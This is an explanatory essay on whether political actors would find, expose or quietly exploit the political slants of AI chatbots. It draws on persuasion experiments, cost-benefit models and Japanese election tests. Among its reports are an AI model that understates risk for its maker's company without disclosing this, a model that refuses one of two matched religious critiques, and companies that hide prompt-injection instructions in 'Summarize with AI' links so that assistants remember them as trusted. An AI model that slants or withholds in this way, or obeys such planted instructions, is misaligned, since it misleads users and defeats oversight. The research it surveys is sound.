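# Whether political and ideological actors would exploit the value slants of AI models

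## The objection and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, learn to write from huge collections of text. In many tests, their answers to political and moral questions have leaned to one side. A slant is a consistent tendency to favour one political or moral side across different questions and wordings.

One argument holds that people discover a model's biases mainly when somebody can make money from them, so slants in its values go unnoticed. The objection is that political and ideological actors can also benefit from finding these slants.

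### The argument from profit, and the reply

Suppose an online shop's chatbot recommends products and favours any listing with the words "family-owned" in its first line. One seller notices, adds the words and sells more, and others copy the trick. Soon thousands of listings open with the same phrase and customers complain. The sellers have exposed the flaw without any testing by the developer, who now has a reason to fix it and many examples to train against.

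Suppose the same chatbot, when asked how to divide an estate, tends to recommend equal shares over a larger share for the child who nursed the parents. This may affect more people than the shopping quirk, but nobody profits from it. Each family sees one sensible-looking answer and moves on. According to the argument, exploitation leaves traces that let developers repair a slant, but exploiters look only for slants that make them money.

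Real cases lend some support to both parts. Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking the button tells the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers could find these instructions because they are in the link itself, and they counted over 50 different ones from 31 companies in 14 industries. Unprofitable leanings are harder to see. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. No single user could have spotted this, since it appears only when someone changes the company's name and compares the answers. However, researchers did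 spot it without a profit motive, and the argument tends to leave out the academics and journalists who also look for such leanings.

The objection is that political and ideological actors would also search for slants in AI models, because they benefit from votes, laws, donations and public opinion, even if these aren't counted as revenue. For example, if a parliament took up a bill to make equal shares the legal default for estates, campaigners on both sides would have a reason to find out which way chatbots lean on the question. A slant that was previously not worth exploiting would then become valuable to them.

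This reply assumes that political actors look for slants and that their use of a slant exposes it. The first can be true without the second. Odd listings and angry customers expose a shopping trick, but a party that finds a chatbot slanted in its favor has good reason to keep quiet, and voters who read a slanted answer rarely know what an even-handed one would have been. Political motives might therefore lead people to find slants without getting them fixed.

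### How a slant gets into an answer

A developer builds a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including web pages and books. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it on example conversations and rewards the kinds of answers that human raters, or other AI models, prefer.

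Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes more to models' political leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sorted documents from the training data of three open model families in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* About one in twenty pretraining documents took a political side, but across the datasets left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in the data at 0.88, and most base models already showed this correlation.

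Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, also blame post-training, though for a different leaning. They tested seven base models and the post-trained version of each on descriptions of clashes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had strayed over its border. The models had to pick one side as having acted more justifiably, without hedging. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China as a base model, but after post-training it favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction its maker's home country would suggest, though with so few pairs that split could easily be chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have leanings their test doesn't reveal.

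Both findings can be right. Opinions about welfare and migration are common in ordinary web text, while a preference for one's own country in a border incident may depend more on who writes and rates the post-training examples. This difference matters for the objection because outsiders can add text to the web and hope it ends up in the next round of pretraining, but they can influence post-training only by putting pressure on the company.

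An operator can change a chatbot's slant after training through the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's question. The operator can rewrite it without retraining the model, so a slant can appear or disappear from one day to the next. System prompts seem less useful for correcting a slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt that Anthropic had published to make Claude even-handed. The tone of the answers became more alike for left-wing and right-wing topics, but the answers lost about as much in helpfulness, and the combined score hardly changed.

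Finally, many chatbots search the web before they reply and build the answer out of the pages they find. This gives rise to a distinction that matters for who can exploit what. A trained slant comes from the model's training and shows even when the model cannot search. A source slant comes from which web pages the model finds, trusts and cites. (A slant from the system prompt is neither.)

Turning off web search is the obvious way to test whether a model's slant comes from its sources or its training, but the result can be mixed. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) found that five models directed left-leaning Japanese voters to the Communist Party even though other parties held the same positions. They traced this to the party's open website, at a time when major Japanese news outlets were blocking AI companies' crawlers. But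 when they reran four of the models without web search, all four still leaned the same way, two of them much less strongly, so some of the lean evidently came from training.

### Why many products share one slant

A few companies train the most capable models, and many other firms rent those models to run their own search tools, tutors and writing assistants. A firm that rents a model also gets its trained slant, and may never learn that the slant exists.

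The general worry is called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make a group's decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is the more accurate choice for each member alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts that other researchers extended the concern to large general-purpose models, whose biases may spread to every application built on them.

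Rival companies' models also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. These were exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about politics. The Japanese result, in which models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all arrived at the same party, is more direct evidence.

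Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt several of the standard complaints about monoculture and point out that a single system combining many algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately. The objection requires only that a slant found in one product can often be exploited in many others, which could be true even if monoculture is good on balance. Sharing also helps with repairs, since a developer's fix to a widely rented model reaches every product that takes the update.

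### Gaining from a slant without exploiting it

Discussions of political bias in AI often fail to distinguish between actors who benefit from a slant without doing anything, actors who use an existing slant, and actors who create a new one.

Governments are the clearest example of benefiting without acting. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial chatbots describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They attribute this to state-controlled writing, which fills the web in those languages and ends up in training data. They believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", but warn that states may come to use it on purpose. Because a government that benefits in this way has not searched for a quirk or exploited one, its gain does not answer the claim that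 only profitable biases get found.

The objection predicts harnessing, which means using or extending a slant for one's own ends without drawing attention to it. A campaign would be harnessing a slant if it discovered that chatbots respond more favorably to its housing plan whenever the question mentions young families, and then printed that question on its leaflets with the advice to "ask any AI".

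Seeding means publishing material mainly so that AI models will train on it or cite it. The answer engine optimization (AEO) industry serves this purpose by shaping web content so that chatbots find and repeat it. Seeding is a less clear case of exploiting an existing slant, because it creates a new one. But it may work only because models share some quirk, such as favoring open, clearly written pages, in which case anyone who seeds material is exploiting that quirk.

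There is decent evidence for habits of this sort. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) classified the sources that four search-enabled models cited during the Japanese election. Between 25% and 44% of citations went to pages that parties, candidates and others publish about themselves, and at most 3% to independent institutions such as government agencies. They also had a model rewrite election pages in eleven different ways and measured how often a chosen candidate or party then appeared in the answers. Rewrites with no named beneficiary rarely helped anyone in particular, but rewrites for a named candidate or party more often did, especially when the new version was better organised or argued against the alternatives. The experiment is limited in what it can prove because the search engine had already picked the page before the rewriting began, and the count treated a hostile mention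 the same as a friendly one.

Seeding counts in favour of the objection when it relies on a tendency that models share and the people behind it know this. A contract that promises placement in chatbot answers would show both. Publishing a lot, as parties always have, is not exploitation by itself.

### Exposing, harnessing and the evidence for each

A political actor who finds a slant can also publicize it to discredit it or get it changed. This is how politics would create pressure to correct value slants, as greedy sellers do with shopping quirks by exploiting them.

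Exposing a slant is easy to document because it happens in public, in a dated report, hearing or letter to the company. But anyone can complain of bias, whether or not it exists, to get more favourable treatment later, a tactic known as "working the referees". An exposure therefore counts only if a test by someone with no stake in the dispute also finds the slant.

Harnessing has the opposite problem. The people who do it don't want a record, and evidence tends to surface through contracts, disclosure filings, leaks or a consultant's boasting. Microsoft's researchers had hidden instructions to find, but a well-organised page that suits a chatbot's tendencies looks like any other well-organised page. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that harnessing is rare.

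### Correction, entrenchment and reversal

If a slant becomes public, a change to the model counts as a correction if it brings answers closer to even treatment or accuracy. Showing this requires a test run before and after the change, and a company's announcement that it has dealt with the problem is not enough.

Phan and colleagues provide an example of such evidence. They gave models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as a critique of Christianity and a critique of Islam. GPT-5.5 wrote a long indictment of Christianity but declined to make a general attack on Islam, offering narrower criticisms with many qualifications. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own. The team then retrained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat such pairs alike. Its score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. They measured both because a model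 can appear balanced by hedging about everything. Other AI models assigned the scores, and the topics were largely American, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the method.

Entrenchment is the opposite outcome, in which the slant becomes larger, harder to detect or harder to remove. For instance, a company might train its chatbot to decline when asked to choose between two parties. A forced-choice test would then detect little of the slant that remained in the adjectives and caveats of longer answers. Paired requests, identical except for the party named, would still reveal it.

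A reversal replaces a slant with one in the opposite direction. A test can distinguish a reversal from a correction only if its scale has a midpoint and room on both sides. If the test measures only how far the model has moved from its old position, an overshoot would count as a success.

Some scholars reject the idea that removing a left-wing lean would correct anything. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training models to be harmless and honest necessarily produces a left lean, because these aims favour avoiding harm, fairness and scientific consensus. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives, have no comparable place in the training. He thinks the lean arises in post-training, which is hard to reconcile with what Ceron and colleagues found in base models. He also supports his claim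 mostly with correlations, which are weak evidence that the lean is necessary.

But he is right that being even-handed can conflict with being accurate. If one party denies that a vaccine works, a chatbot that takes a position halfway between the parties becomes more even-handed and less accurate. No fact settles whether parents should leave equal shares to their children, so a chatbot's answer to that question can be judged only on even-handedness. Many political questions have both a factual part and a part that no fact can settle, so a company's claim to have corrected a slant means little unless we know whether its test measured accuracy or even-handedness.

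## What a slant is worth, and when exposing it pays

For a party that learns of a slant, whether to act on it depends on how many people's views the slanted answers change, and by how much. Researchers have measured this mostly with chatbots they had told to take a side, so their figures need adjusting downward before they apply to an ordinary product.

### How far biased chatbots move people

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each person got a liberal, conservative or neutral version at random. Hidden instructions gave the first two their slants, while the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political quiz. The participants knew they were using AI but not that it might be biased.

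In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. Most began by asking what the topic was. Democrats who used the conservative version ended up more favorable to the conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version ended up less favorable. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and showed the chatbot a draft. After feedback from the conservative version, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

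Only 54% of the people who used a biased version said afterwards that it was biased. Those who noticed had moved about as much as those who hadn't, though the sample was too small to settle the point. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. Fisher and colleagues suspect this happened because the topics were obscure and party leaders had given people no cue about what to think. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) similarly reports that, in spoken conversations, a chatbot shifted opinions even when it had no instruction to argue for a side.

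Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). On a 100-point scale of preference between the two, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved 2.3 points towards him, or 1.5 according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In Canada and Poland, before the 2025 elections, a candidate's opponents moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

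The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying evidence. When the researchers forbade the chatbots from using facts in the Canadian experiment, the gap between people who had talked to the two rival chatbots shrank from 10 points to about 4. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than their rivals. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that this kind of persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know.

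The largest effect in this set of experiments came from a ballot question. Shortly before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues assigned 193 people without strong views to a chatbot arguing for yes or for no, and the two groups ended up 23 points apart. Most voters have already made up their minds about a presidential candidate, which is often not the case with a ballot question. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) found voters turning to chatbots particularly for minor races that get little news coverage. A slant is therefore probably worth most in contests that few people follow.

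Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI models moved people about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Among the models Chen, Kalla and Le tested, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so the same slant could have more effect in one company's product than in another's, even with equal numbers of users.

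### Why an ordinary slant is worth less

Most of these experiments tested models that had been told to persuade people, whereas an ordinary chatbot with a slant has no such instruction. Its slant might be a kinder adjective for one party's tax plan or a missing objection to it. Lin and colleagues' participants also spent the whole conversation on the election, without interruption from a rival campaign, and reported their views immediately afterwards. Between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later in the studies that checked, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a very large British experiment. The results for chatbots told to persuade are therefore best read as an upper bound on what an ordinary slant can do.

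Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up on its own. The second used the same chatbot without the covert instructions. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

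People seldom talk politics with a chatbot, which probably explains much of the difference. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so they think survey experiments overstate the danger. A slant that nobody designed should persuade people less than eight weeks of deliberate argument.

The bound may not be strict, for two reasons. First, the 1-point figure is an average over everyone in the covert group, presumably including people who hardly ever raised the subject, and someone who asks about it every day might move more. Second, people resist persuasion when they expect it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that said the chatbot aimed to persuade them and quoted its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study,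 by at least 2 points each. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, while users of a slanted product get no such warning. This could make an unannounced slant somewhat stronger per minute of conversation, but the covert chatbot was also unannounced and still had very little effect.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviewed the persuasion studies and found no sign of comparable effects in actual politics, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can buy the technology. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told the New York Times that it would be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots at all (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). A slant in a popular product avoids this problem because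 people already use the product.

### From opinions to votes

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps. A voter must receive the message and then accept it. The experiments above mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers made sure everyone received the message.

Few Americans still turn to chatbots for information about elections. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were doing so for that year's elections. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people, who are more likely to vote in most elections. Of the 8%, three quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions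 about how to vote. Chatbots don't always give such suggestions. ChatGPT told a West Virginia voter interviewed by NPR that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose.

Suppose that 300,000 people vote in a race, that 8% of them ask a chatbot about it, and that 2% of those who ask switch from one candidate to the other because of the chatbot's slant. Then 24,000 people ask and 480 switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 960 votes.

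All three inputs are assumptions. Pew's 8% refers to adults, and voters may differ. The 2% is generous for an ordinary slant. It is roughly what Lin and colleagues found for chatbots that were openly campaigning. After the conversations, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points with the pro-Trump one. Some of these gains may have come from people who had backed neither candidate, and winning such a vote changes the margin by one instead of two. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP in *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that intentions are not the same as votes.

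The assumed share of people who ask could be too low. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May survey of 1,892 people, found that 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Plans in May are weaker evidence than reported use in October, but many more people see AI summaries at the top of search results without thinking of them as a chatbot. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

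| Assumption | Share who ask | Share of those who switch | Votes that move | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8% | 2% | 480 | 960 |
| Weaker slant | 8% | 1% | 240 | 480 |
| Only people who want voting suggestions (Pew Research Center) | 3.2% | 2% | 192 | 384 |
| Wider use (Caucus AI) | 15% | 2% | 900 | 1,800 |

In the base case, the margin changes by about a third of a percentage point, which would decide only a very close race. But a slant in a widely used model affects every race at once and in the same direction, unlike a local scandal or a good television advertisement.

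### When the losing side speaks up

Suppose a candidate's staff discover that a popular chatbot leans against her. Exposing the slant pays when

p × L + M > c

Here p is the chance that exposure leads to a correction in time, and L is the loss the correction would remove. M is what the accuser gains in attention, money or support, whether or not the chatbot changes. c is what the accuser spends on tests and publicity, plus any trouble that follows.

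As an invented example, suppose the candidate would pay $100 for each vote of margin. With the 960 votes from the base case, L is $96,000. If the chance of a correction before polling day is one in ten, p × L is $9,600. Running a careful test and publicising it might cost $30,000. The candidate then has no reason to speak up unless she expects it to bring her more than $20,400 worth of attention or donations.

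If the same slant costs her national party $96,000 in each of 30 close races, the total loss is $2.88 million, and a one-in-ten chance of removing the slant is worth $288,000. The party should therefore pay for the test even if nobody notices the announcement. Without the party, each of the 30 candidates might wait for another to pay, since a correction would help them all equally. Whether a slant is exposed therefore depends a good deal on whether those it hurts have an organisation that acts for all of them.

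The chance of a correction depends on the kind of slant and how close the election is. A company can rewrite a system prompt overnight, but a trained slant may last until the next model, which could arrive after the election. With a source slant, the losing side may also have a better option than exposing it. If chatbots favour a party because its website is open to them and clearly written, as seems to have happened in Japan, its rivals can improve their own sites. The rule above leaves out this option because it compares exposure only with silence, but a party that can get its own pages cited for $10,000 has little reason to spend $30,000 on exposing the slant.

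Exposure can also reduce the loss without any change to the model, if it makes users wary. The persuasion card in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did this, but it was specific and appeared just before the conversation. A plain label in the same experiment had little effect, and Fisher and colleagues' participants were swayed just as much when they noticed the bias. A headline saying that chatbots are biased probably protects few people. A report that prints two answers to the same question, with only the party's name changed, might protect more of those who read it.

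The weakness here is that an accuser can collect M without being right. When no slant exists, L is zero and the rule reduces to M > c. The cost c is usually lower too, because a false accusation needs only an unflattering screenshot and a press release, while a careful test needs hundreds of paired questions. If the screenshot and press release cost $5,000 and the fundraising email brings in $50,000, the accusation pays even though the chatbot treats both parties alike.

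Accusing an AI company of bias may bring a further reward if the company tilts its answers towards the accuser to stop the complaints. Politicians used this tactic, known as working the referees, on newspapers long before chatbots. The main restraint is the chance that someone reruns the test and embarrasses the accuser, which is part of c. That embarrassment may do little harm if supporters hear the accusation but never the rebuttal.

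Since p × L seems to be small for most single campaigns, M will often determine whether exposing a slant is worthwhile. This weakens the hope that politics will bring slants to light, because the actors most likely to complain are those with the most to gain from complaining, such as a candidate with a large following or an advocacy group that raises money from outrage. They aren't necessarily the ones whom slants hurt most. A small party with a good case but no audience may find a real slant and decide that publicising it isn't worth the expense.

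### When the favoured side keeps quiet

For the side that benefits, a correction is a loss. Call its benefit from the slant G. It would reveal the slant only when

M > p × G + c

so the credit for honesty would have to exceed both the expected loss and the cost of the announcement. During a campaign this must be rare. A party might still do it if a rival were about to publish the same finding and going first looked better than having to explain the silence.

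A party that keeps quiet can simply go on receiving the benefit, or it can harness the slant. Harnessing pays when

(1 − q) × H > q × D + k

H is the extra gain from harnessing the slant, q is the chance that someone catches the party in time to stop it, D is the damage if that happens, and k is the cost of the work. D includes losing the benefit the party was already getting without harnessing the slant, because a scandal could lead the company to correct the slant.

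Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H is $96,000, D is $200,000 and k is $20,000. At a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the left side is $86,400 and the right side is $40,000, so harnessing pays. It stops paying when the chance of discovery exceeds about one in four. A party that believes nobody is checking will harness the slant at almost any plausible D.

The size of D is uncertain. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes experiments in the US and UK in which people judged political outreach less acceptable, and a greater threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them. Their willingness to take part fell by a similar small amount in both countries, but only the British drop was statistically significant. People seem to dislike persuasion more than they avoid it. But the participants were reacting to openly described outreach, and a party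 found to have secretly influenced a chatbot's answers might face more anger.

Harnessing a slant gives rivals a stronger motive to expose it. A slant that nobody planned makes a dull news story, so M is low for the rival who finds it, but evidence that a party has been exploiting the slant makes a good story. A cautious party may therefore prefer to leave a useful slant alone. This deterrent works only if rivals can obtain the evidence, and harnessing leaves little of it.

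### Whether rivals bring out the truth

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which someone must decide using information from people who care about the outcome. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition among such people brings out all the relevant information. In their model, these people can withhold facts, but the decision-maker can check any fact they present.

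They found that competition is sometimes unnecessary. A decision-maker who knows what evidence a party must have, and what the party wants, can treat silence as a bad sign. A tenant who asks to see last winter's heating bills and gets an excuse can assume the bills were high. Landlords with low bills then have a reason to show them, and eventually only those with the highest bills have a reason to refuse.

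This fails when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. A tenant who doesn't know that heating bills exist draws no conclusion when a landlord leaves them out, and adding more landlords won't necessarily help if all of them prefer not to mention heating. Competition in general is not enough in such cases, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will then want to reveal what the other wants to hide.

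The second result is the best theoretical support for the view that politics will expose slants. Chatbot users know little about slants, and a developer may not know of every slant in its own model. But two parties competing for the same seat have directly opposed interests. Any slant that helps one hurts the other, so one of them should always want it known.

The result applies here only if three conditions hold, and each can fail: the loser is organised enough to act, the loser can detect the slant, and others can check the claim.

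*An organised loser.* Many slants don't hurt any political party. A lean towards equal inheritance, for example, hurts scattered families. In a system with eight parties, a lean towards one may hurt each of the other seven so little that none investigates. Sometimes the organised parties all benefit, as when a model favours established parties over newcomers or shares an assumption that both main parties hold. They then share an interest in keeping quiet, and can do so without discussing it. Contests that few people follow are again the worst case, because a slant may move each voter further while the losing side has less money and fewer staff to notice it.

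Supporters of the side that a slant hurts may not notice it when they use the product. Barely half of Fisher and colleagues' participants spotted a deliberately strong bias, and some of those could have been guessing. Weaker slants may show up only in paired requests, and because a model's replies to the same question vary, testers must repeat each request enough times to distinguish a slant from chance. Parties that can commission polls can pay for this testing, but they first have to think of doing it. They are more likely to check the answers about their leader than how a chatbot describes the tax rules behind an obscure bill, where the slant might matter more.

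An accusation of slant is more useful to the accuser when others can check it. Milgrom and Roberts assume that false evidence does not survive inspection. A chatbot screenshot is poor evidence by that standard, because the accuser may have left out earlier messages, or asked the question forty times and kept the worst answer. Even an honest tester can be unable to prove the claim a week later, because the company has updated the model or the search results have changed. People may also agree on what the chatbot wrote but disagree on whether to judge it by accuracy or even-handedness.

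In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models how courts and regulators can deter bad behaviour using evidence that people can fake. The cost of producing evidence in his model depends on how a person actually behaved. Fakeable evidence can still be useful if it costs more to produce when the underlying story is false. He even argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice.

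The idea carries over to complaints about chatbots, though Sanchirico does not discuss them. A screenshot takes about the same effort to produce whether or not there is a slant. A published set of 500 paired questions, with the model version, the date and every answer, is fairly easy to produce for someone complaining of a real slant but hard for a false accuser, since a fair choice of questions will show no lean and anyone who reads the list will be able to see a rigged choice. If a developer acted only on complaints backed by such a set, false accusations would be less likely to win concessions, and honest accusers would know what evidence to bring.

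Such a standard would do little about M, because donors and sympathetic journalists can respond to a screenshot on the day it appears, whatever evidence the company asks for. A campaign that wants attention would still find the false accusation worth making, even with no hope of changing the model.

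## Japan and the Netherlands: chatbots that favoured certain parties

Two large tests of chatbots' voting advice, both run by people with no candidate in the race, found that chatbots in each country recommended the same few parties to voters with quite different views. Researchers ran one during Japan's general election of February 2026, and the Dutch data protection authority ran the other before the Dutch general election of October 2025.

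### The Japanese experiment

Japan's prime minister called the election four days before a 13-day campaign began. Voters had little time to study eleven parties, and some voters asked chatbots. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 posts in January that asked Grok election questions on the social network X, according to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*.

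Miyazaki and Hall invented voters and had them ask AI models for advice. Each voter had a gender, lived in the city or the country in one of eleven regions, and held either no political opinion or a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, which makes 25 policy conditions. One voter, for example, said that the constitution was born of reflection on war and that its peace clause, Article 9, should stay. The prompt told the model to search the web and name one party for the proportional vote, in which people choose a party instead of a person. Between 2 and 8 February, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 of these prompts to five models: two from OpenAI, one from Google, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched X.

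A voter's opinion affected the chatbots' recommendations far more than gender or region did. When voters supported amending the constitution, the chatbots recommended the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 50 to 68 percentage points more often than when voters gave no opinion. When voters opposed amendment, the chatbots recommended the Japanese Communist Party 37 to 98 points more often, although Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats opposed it too.

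To check whether the Communists were simply the best match, Miyazaki and Hall used a questionnaire that the Yomiuri had sent to all the parties. The table compares the parties' answers with the models' behaviour on six issues.

| Voter's opinion | Change in Communist recommendations, lowest to highest model (points) | Parties that gave the Communists' answer, including the Communists |
|---|---|---|
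| Keep the constitution as it is | +37 to +98 | 3 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 to +100 | 7 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +28 to +91 | 4 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 to +48 | 6 |
| Admit more foreign workers | −7 to +6 | 3 |
| Stop taxing food purchases | −7 to +6 | 6 |

Corporate donations are the clearest case. Seven of the eleven parties wanted a ban, including the far-right Sanseito, yet the version of Grok that searched X chose the Communists almost every time. But left-leaning opinions did not always help the Communists. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP to most voters who wanted more foreign workers, although the LDP had given the Yomiuri a neutral answer and three other parties leaned towards admitting more. The models were not carefully matching voters to party positions.

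The figures near 100 exaggerate how strongly a model favours one party. Suppose three parties fit a voter equally well, but the model rates the Communists slightly higher. If it has to name one party, it may name them nearly every time, whereas an answer listing all three would show almost no slant. The same caution applies to tests that make chatbots choose between American candidates. Even a slight preference still matters to a voter who asks for one party, because that voter gets only one name.

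The order of the parties in the prompts may also have influenced the answers. The Communists were listed before Reiwa and the Social Democrats, and a model might favour the first suitable party listed. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the parties that wanted to ban corporate donations came before the Communists.

When voters gave no opinion, the lean towards the Communists mostly disappeared. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of these cases, while the Communists' share ranged from zero to 7% across the five models. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually declined to choose. The percentages are rough because each model gave only 216 to 306 such answers. Still, anyone who had asked the chatbots which party to vote for without giving an opinion would have missed the slant, or concluded that they favoured the government.

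When given no opinion, the models also recommended Team Mirai less than its popularity warranted. Team Mirai is a new party that campaigns on technology, and its leader had used AI heavily to reach voters in an earlier race. It won nearly four million votes and its first eleven seats in the lower house, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026). The Communists hold roughly 0.9% of the seats there, according to Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. We can't infer from these results how many votes the chatbots moved, since nobody knows how the parties would have done without them. But a party could evidently do well without the chatbots' help, and Team Mirai's skill with AI did not lead them to recommend it.

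### An open party newspaper and closed news sites

Miyazaki and Hall trace the slant to the text the models can access. The Communist Party publishes its roughly century-old newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (Red Flag), online for free, while many large Japanese news sites use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. If crawlers comply, a chatbot can still access the party's version of the news but not the independent reporting that might contradict it. Crawlers can ignore the file, and in 2025 the newspaper publishers' association called on AI companies to respect it. Hall adds that two national papers, the Asahi and the Nikkei, have sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each.

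The models used the Communist Party's website. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while national newspapers were the most common in 13%. This fits Zhang and Xiao's count of citations during the same election.

Grok is harder to explain. When it searched only the web, national newspapers were the leading source in 48% of its answers, and it cited the Nikkei more than any other site. Yet it directed opponents of constitutional amendment to the Communists more reliably than the OpenAI and Google models did. Grok may have seen only a headline and a summary of the articles it linked to, but newspapers were still less absent from its sources than the explanation requires. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, Hall says that all the major Japanese outlets have locked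 AI models out, which goes further than his own data. The paper describes the loss of newspapers only as something that could happen if blocking became more effective.

Under this explanation, models also treat the party's newspaper as journalism. To test this, Miyazaki and Hall gave four models 30 web addresses and asked them to label each as news media or public relations. The addresses were for newspapers, broadcasters, the news pages of all eleven parties and six decoys, such as a university and a pop group. Each model labelled them 100 times with web search and 100 times without, in a new order each time.

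The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters. They were much less consistent about the parties' pages, and under certain conditions they labelled some of these as news nearly every time. Web search did not reliably help, and sometimes made the mistake more common.

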